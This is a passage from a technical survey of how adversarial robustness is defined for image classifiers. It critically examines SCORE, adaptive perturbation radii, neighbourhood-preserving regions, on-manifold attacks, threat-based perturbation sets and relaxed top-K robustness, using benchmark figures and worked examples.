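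In a second run they minimised the standard risk, with Euclidean distance in place of the KL divergence, and tracked both the standard risk and SCORE during training. Both fell for roughly the first 100 steps. When the standard risk reached about 0.12, which is approximately the value of $C$ here, SCORE began to rise while the standard risk kept falling. From then on, the network was becoming smoother than the truth.

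The theorem implies that SCORE is at least $C - M$ once $M$ has fallen below $C$, but SCORE could start rising before then. With the KL divergence, the rise began well before the corresponding bound would have required it.

Pang and colleagues suggest that this also explains why long adversarial training eventually harms a network, an effect that Rice and co-authors reported in 2020. They do not regard the explanation as conclusive, and that effect differs from the one in the demonstration. Rice and co-authors found that robust accuracy gets worse on test images while it keeps improving on training images, with copied labels in both cases, which is a failure to generalise from limited data. In the demonstration, 60,000 examples cover a single dimension, so the training and test data hardly differ, and the standard risk keeps improving.

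The third demonstration used only six training examples. SCORE again recovered the true curve better than the alternatives, which Pang and colleagues present as evidence that it makes better use of data. But the advantage may come from extra information, because SCORE compares the network with the true probabilities throughout an interval of width 2 around each example, while ordinary training uses the truth only at the six points themselves.

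### Benchmark results with a substitute loss

Minimising SCORE directly on images requires knowing how the true label probabilities change as the pixel values change. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this with a generative model, but the estimates were too noisy to use for training. They instead minimise $M$, the standard risk with a different measure of error, because $M + C$ is an upper bound on SCORE and $C$ does not depend on the network.

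Plain distances worked poorly in practice. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained with Euclidean distance between probabilities reached an ordinary accuracy of 78.0%. Squaring the distance raised this to 83.4% and raised accuracy under a ten-step attack from 52.7% to 54.0%. Pang and colleagues extended their theorem to cover functions of a distance such as its square, and used the squared error in their main experiments.

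They put it into TRADES, which penalises changes in the output with a weight $\beta$, and compared the results with those of Rebuffi et al. (2021), who used the same architectures and the same million generated images. Each cell gives the ordinary accuracy followed by the robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Rebuffi and co-authors | Squared error, $\beta = 4$ | Squared error, $\beta = 3$ |
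|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 85.97%, 60.73% | 88.10%, 61.51% | 88.61%, 61.04% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 86.94%, 63.58% | 88.57%, 63.74% | 89.01%, 63.35% |
| CIFAR-100, smaller | 59.18%, 30.81% | 62.08%, 31.40% | 63.66%, 31.08% |
| CIFAR-100, larger | 60.46%, 33.49% | 63.99%, 33.65% | 65.56%, 33.05% |

Ordinary accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on CIFAR-100, while robust accuracy changed by less than a point in either direction. Pang and colleagues got these results with half as many passes through the data. Their networks ranked near the top of RobustBench in 2022, although Gowal and co-authors had already reached 66.10% on CIFAR-10 with 100 million generated images. The 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues has since overtaken both.

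It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the squared error. With $\beta = 6$, the smaller CIFAR-10 network averaged 86.6% ordinary and 60.8% robust accuracy, close to the results of Rebuffi and co-authors. Most of the improvement in ordinary accuracy appeared only with a lower $\beta$, which puts less weight on robustness. With $\beta = 4$, robust accuracy averaged 61.1% over repeated runs, so the 61.5% in the table comes from an above-average run.

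A cleaner comparison used a smaller network, no extra images and averages over five runs. In TRADES, with $\beta = 6$ for both losses, replacing the KL divergence with the squared error raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 83.5% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged, at 49.1% and 49.4%. In the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, using the squared error raised robust accuracy from 48.4% to 49.4% and slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. The squared error therefore appears useful, at least for networks of this size.

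### Still trained and tested on copied labels

These gains do not show that training against the true label at each point works, because none of the networks was trained that way. The training data contain one label per image and no probabilities for perturbed images. The loss still compares the output at $x'$ with the label of $x$. Only the formula for the difference has changed, and a researcher could have tried the squared error without the theory behind SCORE.

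The bound gives little assurance that the substitute leads to a low SCORE. Pang and colleagues' theorem for the squared error can be written as

$$|S - C| \;\le\; \sqrt{M_{\mathrm{sq}}},$$

where $M_{\mathrm{sq}}$ is the standard risk with squared distance. As training lowers $M_{\mathrm{sq}}$, it forces SCORE towards $C$. That is an improvement if SCORE starts out above $C$, but a network that had matched the truth would have a SCORE of zero, and further training on the substitute would push it away. One could avoid this by stopping early, but the right moment depends on $C$, which is unknown for photographs.

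The evaluation also uses copied labels. Pang and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to assume the most probable label stays the same within the ball, even though its probability changes. If so, the corrupted-instance and error-region risks are equal, and AutoAttack measures both. Their objection to the standard formula is therefore that it holds the probabilities constant, not that it holds the label constant. In the cat example, the probability falls from 90% to 60%, but "cat" is still the right answer, and a network that gives either figure passes the test.

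If the most probable label does change, the benchmark penalizes a network for achieving SCORE's aim, because a network that followed the true probabilities would change its answer with them and lose robust accuracy. According to a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, the most probable label does change for some CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. SCORE's definition covers such cases, and Pang and colleagues point out that its set of allowed inputs need not be a small ball, but their experiments do not test this.

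SCORE also has the problem that a data distribution doesn't determine label probabilities for images it can never produce. One could instead collect many people's labels for each perturbed image and compare the network's probabilities with the proportion of people who chose each class. CIFAR-10H provides such proportions, but only for unaltered test images.

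## Changing the set of perturbations instead of the label

Instead of replacing the copied label, as SCORE does, other proposals keep it and exclude the perturbations for which it would be wrong. Each input $x$ gets its own set of allowed inputs $S(x)$ in place of the ball $B_r(x)$, and a classifier passes at $x$ if it predicts $c(x)$ throughout that set. Ideally, the set contains only inputs with the same true label:

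$$S(x) \subseteq \{x' : c(x') = c(x)\}.$$

If the set contains only perturbations that preserve the true label, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree. Suggala and colleagues' definition restricts perturbations in this way, using a reference classifier to determine whether the label changes. But constructing the set requires knowing where the true label changes. Researchers have used distances between examples, generative models and the directions from one photograph to another as substitutes for that knowledge.

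### A radius for each input

The smallest change is to keep the ball but let its radius vary. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, first ask how large a single radius can safely be. They start from the Bayes classifier $g$ and give inputs that never occur the label of the class whose data lie closer. The margin rate is the share of inputs that have a differently labelled point within a distance $r$:

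$$\Phi(r) = \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\exists\, x' \in B_r(x) : g(x') \ne g(x)\right].$$

If the Bayes classifier supplies the true label, the locally constant label assumption holds at radius $r$ exactly when $\Phi(r) = 0$.

Their theorem covers margin rates that are small but not zero. If $\Phi(r) \le \epsilon$, any classifier with the lowest corrupted-instance risk has ordinary error within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, and the Bayes classifier has corrupted-instance risk within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. If every input also has only one possible label, the two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs. In the earlier problem with evenly spread inputs and a threshold at 0.5, the margin rate is $2r$, so at a radius of 0.1 the theorem allows up to 20% disagreement. The thresholds with the lowest risk, from 0.4 to 0.6, are wrong on at most 10% of inputs.

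When labels are uncertain, two classifiers can have similar adversarial risks and still disagree widely. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over two separate rectangles of height 2, and label 1 has a probability of 55% in the upper half of each rectangle and 45% in the lower half. The Bayes classifier splits both rectangles across the middle and has an ordinary error of 45%. At a radius of 0.1, a tenth of the inputs lie close enough to the split for an attacker to move them across it, so the classifier's adversarial risk is 50.5%. A classifier that labels one whole rectangle 0 and the other 1 has a slightly lower adversarial risk of 50%, but it disagrees with the Bayes classifier on half of all inputs.

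A radius slightly above the safe one can also cause disagreement on half of the data when the labels are certain. Chowdhury and Urner's construction is similar to a problem with two inputs, 0 and 1, which are equally common and have different labels. A threshold at 0.5 is perfectly robust at any radius up to 0.5. At a radius of 0.51, the balls around the two inputs overlap, so every classifier fails on at least one input. The threshold at 0.5 now fails on both. A constant classifier fails on only one, so it is optimal even though it mislabels half of the data. A threshold at 0.52 is also optimal and labels both inputs correctly, so an optimal classifier at this radius can disagree with the labels but doesn't have to. Once the radius exceeds 1, each ball contains the other input, and every optimal classifier mislabels half of the data.

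The jump is abrupt because both inputs are equally far from the boundary. When inputs vary in their distance to the boundary, as in the uniform threshold problem, the disagreement grows gradually with the radius.

#### Four points with two different gaps

A safe radius may still be too small where the classes are far apart. Chowdhury and Urner give an example with four equally likely points in a plane, where the label is 1 if the second coordinate is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. Two of the points are 0.2 apart, so a single radius cannot exceed 0.1 without a conflict between their labels.

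They would prefer a classifier that is as robust as possible everywhere. Their adaptive robust loss counts an input as a failure if the classifier mislabels it or if the classifier's label stays constant over a smaller ball than the Bayes classifier's. The Bayes classifier is perfect under this loss whenever its ordinary error is zero. Computing the loss requires the Bayes classifier, however, so they also define a version that uses only labelled examples. Let $\rho(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest example with a different label. The classifier must then give the label of $x$ to every point within $c\,\rho(x)$, where $c$ is a constant. If $c$ is at most 1/2, balls with different labels cannot overlap. With $c = 1/2$, the four points get these radii:

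| Point | Label | Nearest point with the other label | Distance | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.9) | 0 | (−1, 1.1) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (−1, 1.1) | 1 | (−1, 0.9) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0.9) | 0 | (1, 2) | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 0.9) | 1.1 | 0.55 |

The horizontal line at height 1 classifies all four points correctly and is robust at a uniform radius of 0.1. It fails the adaptive test at (1, 0.9), because the ball around that point crosses the line and reaches up to 1.45, so its adaptive loss is 25%. A boundary at height 1 on the left that steps up to 1.45 on the right has no adaptive loss. No straight line can achieve this, since the two balls on the left touch at height 1 and only a horizontal line fits between them. A uniform radius of 0.55 would protect the points on the right equally well, but every optimal classifier would then mislabel one of the points on the left.

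#### Half the distance between two photographs

The empirical version can be computed for images, but it does not reliably make the copied labels safer. With $c = 1/2$, the smallest radius that any training image would get in the maximum norm is half of the smallest gap that Yang and colleagues measured between classes:

| Dataset | Usual fixed radius | Smallest adaptive radius |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.369 |
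| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.016 | 0.090 |

Every ball would grow, although the proposal is partly meant to avoid radii that are too large. On MNIST, people already saw a new digit in at least 14% of the tested balls at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, 0.106 is 27/255, slightly more than the 25/255 at which Sharif and co-authors reliably misled human labellers. The limit of 1/2 keeps balls around examples of different classes from overlapping, but the true boundary may not lie halfway between the examples. A smaller $c$ would shrink the balls, but we cannot tell from the labelled examples which value is small enough.

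Chowdhury and Urner prove that nearest-neighbour classification still approaches zero error when the training set also includes points sampled from these balls, if each input has only one possible label. The number of examples in their bound grows exponentially with the number of values in each input, so the bound gives no practical assurance for photographs.

Their experiments use curves and shapes in a plane and six small datasets of measurements, such as flower sizes and medical records. They set the radius to two thirds of the distance to the other class, which lets balls with different labels overlap. On one set of wavy curves, adding points from these balls lowered a small network's ordinary error from 10.4% to 3.8%, compared with 7.1% for the best fixed radius. The adaptive method had the lowest ordinary error, or tied for it, on all six measured datasets. Some of these differences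 come from very few cases. The error on a dataset about immunotherapy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%, but the percentages fit a test set of 27 patients, which would mean that the number of errors fell from five to two.

The adaptive loss does not count attacks beyond the chosen radius. An attacker with a budget of 0.15 can move (−1, 0.9) to (−1, 1.05), where the classifier predicts 1. This prediction is correct if the point itself has moved, but if someone has falsified the reading, as in the pressure-tank example, the loss misses a successful attack.

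### Regions that end halfway between classes

A ball stops at the same distance in every direction, even when another class lies in only one of them. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, replace it with a region that can have any shape. Their neighbourhood-preserving classifier is the same extended Bayes classifier that Chowdhury and Urner use to define the margin rate. The region around an input $x$ contains every point that is closer to $x$ than to any possible input of the other class:

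$$V_x = \{x' : \mathrm{dist}(x,x') < \mathrm{dist}(x',\mathcal{X}^{\mathrm{other}})\}.$$

Inputs for which both labels are equally likely belong to $\mathcal{X}^{\mathrm{other}}$ too, so a region cannot extend past them.

In Euclidean distance, this condition becomes a limit on direction. Let $\tilde{x}$ be an input of the other class, and let $u$ be the direction from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$, scaled to length 1. A perturbed input $x+\delta$ is closer to $x$ than to $\tilde{x}$ exactly when

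$$\langle \delta, u\rangle < \tfrac{1}{2}\|\tilde{x}-x\|.$$

The left side is the component of the perturbation towards $\tilde{x}$. Goodfellow's handwritten 4 and 9 are 2.83 apart, so the region around the 4 ends where this component reaches half that distance, 1.41. Random noise of length 4.8, spread over 784 pixels, typically has a component of only about 0.17 in any given direction. The region therefore includes the noisy 4 and excludes the 9. No Euclidean ball around the 4 can do both, because the noisy 4 is farther away than the 9.

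Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that their classifier keeps its label throughout these regions and is as accurate as the Bayes classifier. They also prove that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on larger regions around every input at once, though one can be robust on larger regions around some inputs. With data at 0 and 1, for instance, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 protects 0 against larger changes but 1 only against smaller ones. They therefore describe their classifier as a local maximum. The theorem does not show that the true label changes halfway between differently labeled inputs.

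#### Which methods reach these regions

Some standard algorithms approach the neighbourhood-preserving classifier as the amount of data grows. A $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the $k$ closest training examples, does so if $k$ grows faster than $\log n$ but more slowly than $n$, where $n$ is the number of examples. Kernel classifiers, which give closer examples more weight, do so if the weights fall quickly enough with distance and the kernel's width shrinks slowly enough. Some histogram classifiers, which divide the space into cells and take a vote in each, approach the accuracy of the Bayes classifier but not its robustness regions.

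The logarithm appears because a robust classifier has to be right everywhere in a region, not only at a typical point. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri consider inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the probability of the positive label at $x$ is $x$ itself. Near 0.75, a vote among five neighbours is wrong about 10% of the time. With a million examples, some of the many separate groups of five almost certainly give the wrong answer, and an attacker needs only one. With 201 neighbours, the chance of a wrong vote is less than one in a trillion, so even a search through a million groups would be unlikely to find a wrong vote.

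For photographs, the regions depend on every image that each class could contain. In principle, this solves part of the MNIST problem. If an altered 3 that now looks like an 8 is something a person might have written, it belongs to the data for the 8s, and the region around the 3 excludes it. But a finite training set usually lacks that particular digit, so the estimated region includes it, and a classifier that follows the region will label it a 3. The regions also assign a class to images that show nothing, because even pure noise has a nearest photograph.

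### The most probable class as judge

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, test the label at each perturbed input instead of using distances. They call $x'$ an adversarial example for an input $x$ with label $y$ if the classifier does not predict $y$ at $x'$, although $y$ is still the most probable class there:

$$f(x') \ne y \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(y \mid x') > p(y' \mid x') \ \text{ for every } y' \ne y.$$

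Their toy example has two equally common classes, one always at the input 0 and the other always at $\epsilon$. The classes are separable however small $\epsilon$ is. Moving the input 0 onto $\epsilon$ does not create an adversarial example, because at $\epsilon$ the probability of the original class is 0 and that of the other class is 1. An attacker who can move inputs by $\epsilon$ therefore only seems to defeat every classifier.

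The definition works less well between the two points. The distribution never produces $\epsilon/2$, so neither class has a probability there. A classifier could switch its answer just to the right of 0, and this would not count as a weakness under the definition. Stutz and colleagues apply the definition only to inputs that the distribution can produce, and leave a more general version to future work. Yet they find that ordinary attacks produce images outside the distribution, so the definition does not apply to most of the attacks that researchers study.

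#### Perturbing the content instead of the pixels

To stay within the distribution, Stutz and colleagues assume that the images of each class lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values. They use a generative model that learns to turn a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image. They encode a test image, change its latent code slightly to raise the classifier's loss, and turn the new code back into an image. This may thicken a stroke or remove the tail of a handwritten 8, whereas an ordinary attack would add what looks like random noise.

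They train a separate model for each class. A model trained only on 5s is supposed to produce only 5s, so the attack gives each altered image the original's label without a human check. The method therefore assumes that the generator preserves the label, rather than that the label is constant within a ball around the original image. They acknowledge that their generators for photographs of faces are too poor to make most altered images realistic.

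When the researchers used a single generator for all classes, moving through its latent space could turn one letter into another, even though they limited changes to 0.1 per latent value instead of 0.3. Training on these images slightly reduced test accuracy compared with ordinary training. With class-specific generators, training on perturbed images improved test accuracy on letters from 1,000 fonts and on handwritten characters, especially when there were few training images. The gain on Fashion-MNIST was much smaller, which the researchers attribute to the quality of the generators. The larger gain returned when they used rotations, shifts and similar changes that plausibly leave the label unchanged.

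Robustness to these changes gives almost no protection against ordinary attacks. Stutz and colleagues used an artificial dataset of font images, for which they know the manifold exactly. When they projected attacked images back onto the manifold, they nearly always recovered the original image. The attack had moved the image almost perpendicular to the manifold, in a direction that training on the manifold does not cover. Ordinary attacks succeeded about as often after such training as before, so an attacker who can change pixels freely has no reason to stay within the set.

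### Directions that lead to another class

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, cover perturbations that leave the manifold by measuring how far each one points towards a different class. They call a direction $u$ unsafe at $x$ if moving far enough along it changes the true label. If $g(x,u)$ is the distance to the first change in that direction, the threat of a perturbation is

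$$d(x,\delta) = \sup_{u\ \text{unsafe}} \frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{g(x,u)}.$$

A perturbation that just reaches the boundary along an unsafe direction has a threat of at least 1. If only perturbations with a threat below 1 are allowed, the true labelling function never fails, so robustness and correctness do not conflict.

The exact measure also excludes some harmless perturbations. Suppose the boundary is flat and a distance $D$ from $x$. Moving parallel to it never changes the label, but the diagonal direction at 45 degrees is unsafe and reaches the boundary after $\sqrt{2}\,D$. A parallel move of length $s$ has a component of $s/\sqrt{2}$ along that diagonal, so its threat is $s/(2D)$. Any parallel move longer than $2D$ is therefore outside the set, although it brings the input no closer to the other class. The set thus keeps the copied label correct but leaves out some attacks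 that a good classifier should withstand.

For photographs, Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the unsafe directions from training images. They choose 50 representative images from each of the other 999 classes in ImageNet, which gives nearly 50,000 directions for each photograph. They then assume that the label changes halfway to each representative. The allowed perturbations satisfy

$$\langle \delta,u\rangle \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|\tilde{x}-x\|$$

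for every representative $\tilde{x}$. Apart from the edge of the region, this is the Euclidean condition of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, with the chosen images in place of the whole distribution. The condition is easy to compute and gives a convex set, so existing attacks can be adapted to stay inside it.

#### What the ImageNet experiments test

They compared the new measure with the maximum norm, the Euclidean norm and DreamSim, a neural network trained to predict how similar two images look to people. The safe changes were corruptions such as noise, blur or snow, in 150 combinations of type and severity, applied to 5,000 photographs. The unsafe changes turned one photograph completely into a photograph of another class. No limit on the maximum norm separated the two groups, because harmless noise and blur can change some pixels by nearly their full range. The new measure and DreamSim both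 separated most corruptions from the unsafe changes. The new measure needs no human similarity judgements, and it avoids the known vulnerability of neural distance measures to adversarial attacks.

The unsafe changes in this test are unusually easy to recognise. Moving all the way to a representative image has a threat of at least 2 by construction, which is twice the limit. The experiment doesn't include the difficult cases, which are small strokes that turn a 3 into an 8, or perturbations after which a horse no longer looks like a horse. Nobody asked people to label images near the limit, such as a half-and-half blend of a cat and a truck, which is exactly at the limit.

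Heavy fog and similar corruptions often received a high threat. Muthukumar and colleagues explain that such changes remove most of the information in the image. Fog also moves a photograph towards plain grey, which brings it closer to many other photographs. If a person can still recognise the object, an attacker can use the fog to fool a classifier without affecting the classifier's score.

Muthukumar and colleagues also tested six robust ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench. With perturbations of up to 16/255 in the maximum norm, the best had a robust accuracy of 25% and the worst 4%. When the new measure, threat, was also limited, these figures rose to 32% and 17%. They regard the increase as evidence that the threat limit removes unsafe corruptions. But they describe both limits as 16/255, and a threat of 16/255, or about 0.06, is far below 1, the value at which the label changes in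 their theory. A perturbation within 16/255 in the maximum norm can reach a threat of 1 only if the root-mean-square difference between the photograph and a representative of another class is at most about 32/255 per colour value. Few unrelated photographs are that similar, so the threat limit must have removed mostly perturbations that are safe under the theory.

The attack was also weaker under the combined limits because they ran AutoAttack with only the maximum-norm limit and then moved its results into the smaller set, instead of searching that set directly. They acknowledge that an attack designed for the smaller set would often give lower, more accurate figures.

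### A model in which the harmless directions are known

A researcher who stipulates the true function can identify the label-preserving directions exactly. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) study a linear model in which one direction carries all the information about the output and $d$ other directions carry none. A perturbation at right angles to the informative direction cannot change the true output, however large it is. The task is regression, so they ask how far such a perturbation can move the prediction.

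Ranade and Sahai's linear predictors are combinations of training examples. Each example contains the informative direction along with a large irrelevant part, so the learned predictor has some weight on irrelevant directions. They call this part of the predictor the nuisance residue. If its length is $a$, random irrelevant variation shifts the prediction by about $a$, while an attacker who aligns a perturbation of length $r$ with the residue shifts it by $ra$.

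One of their numerical cases has 50,000 irrelevant directions, 500 training examples, and an informative direction with 100 times the variance of any other. The best predictor of this kind has a squared test error of about 0.01, compared with 1 for always predicting zero, and its residue has a length of about 0.1. The irrelevant part of a typical input has a length of about 224 but shifts the prediction by only about 0.1, because it barely aligns with the residue. A perturbation of length 10 that is aligned with the residue shifts the prediction by about 1, which is as much as the true output typically varies. Training on 100 times as many examples would reduce this sensitivity only about tenfold.

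As in the example by Suggala and colleagues with many irrelevant features, all labels here are correct, so the vulnerability cannot come from giving a perturbed input the wrong label. The model also shows that perturbations need a size limit even when they preserve the label. Without one, an attacker could change the output of any predictor with a nonzero residue by any amount. For photographs, nobody knows a set of directions that leave the label unchanged at every distance.

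Perturbations along the informative direction change the correct answer, and the restricted test does not measure whether the prediction changes too. A model that always predicts zero is perfectly robust to the allowed perturbations. Every proposal that only removes label-changing perturbations has the same gap, because it does not test for invariance-based adversarial examples.

### Accepting more than one answer

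*Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) keeps the ball of perturbations but relaxes what the classifier must do inside it. It bases the relaxed requirement on top-$k$ accuracy, a common measure that counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the classifier's $k$ highest-scoring ones. An input between two classes can then receive both labels instead of only one.

Leino and Fredrikson define relaxed top-$K$ robustness so that ordinary robustness always satisfies it. For $K=2$, the definition requires only that either the top class or the set of the top two classes stay the same throughout the ball. Always requiring the set of two to stay the same would not relax ordinary robustness, because it would exclude some points where the predicted class is robust. For example, a small perturbation may change a classifier's second choice from dog to fox while the classifier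 remains certain that the image shows a cat.

For example, suppose a network gives an image scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.8 for dog and −1.0 for truck, and the difference between any two scores can change by at most 10 per unit of distance in the maximum norm. The gap of 0.2 between cat and dog guarantees that cat stays the top class only up to a distance of 0.02, which is less than the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.031. The gap of 2.8 between dog and truck guarantees that cat and dog both stay above truck up to a distance of 0.28. At 0.031, the image therefore gets a relaxed certificate but not an ordinary one.

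Calculating this guarantee requires only the true label used to check accuracy, so it can be done for photographs whenever the network has a usable bound on its scores. In an artificial problem with overlapping classes, Leino and Fredrikson's certified network gave the relaxed guarantee where the classes overlap. An ordinary guarantee would force the network to choose one class there.

The classes in the relaxed guarantee come from the network's scores, and nobody checks that they include the true label at every point in the ball. If a perturbation changes an image of a cat into one of a truck, the guarantee for cat and dog excludes the correct label. An attacker can also change the network's top prediction from cat to dog while the image still shows a cat. That may be acceptable in a search for pet photographs, but in face recognition the two classes could be two people, only one of whom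 is authorized to enter.
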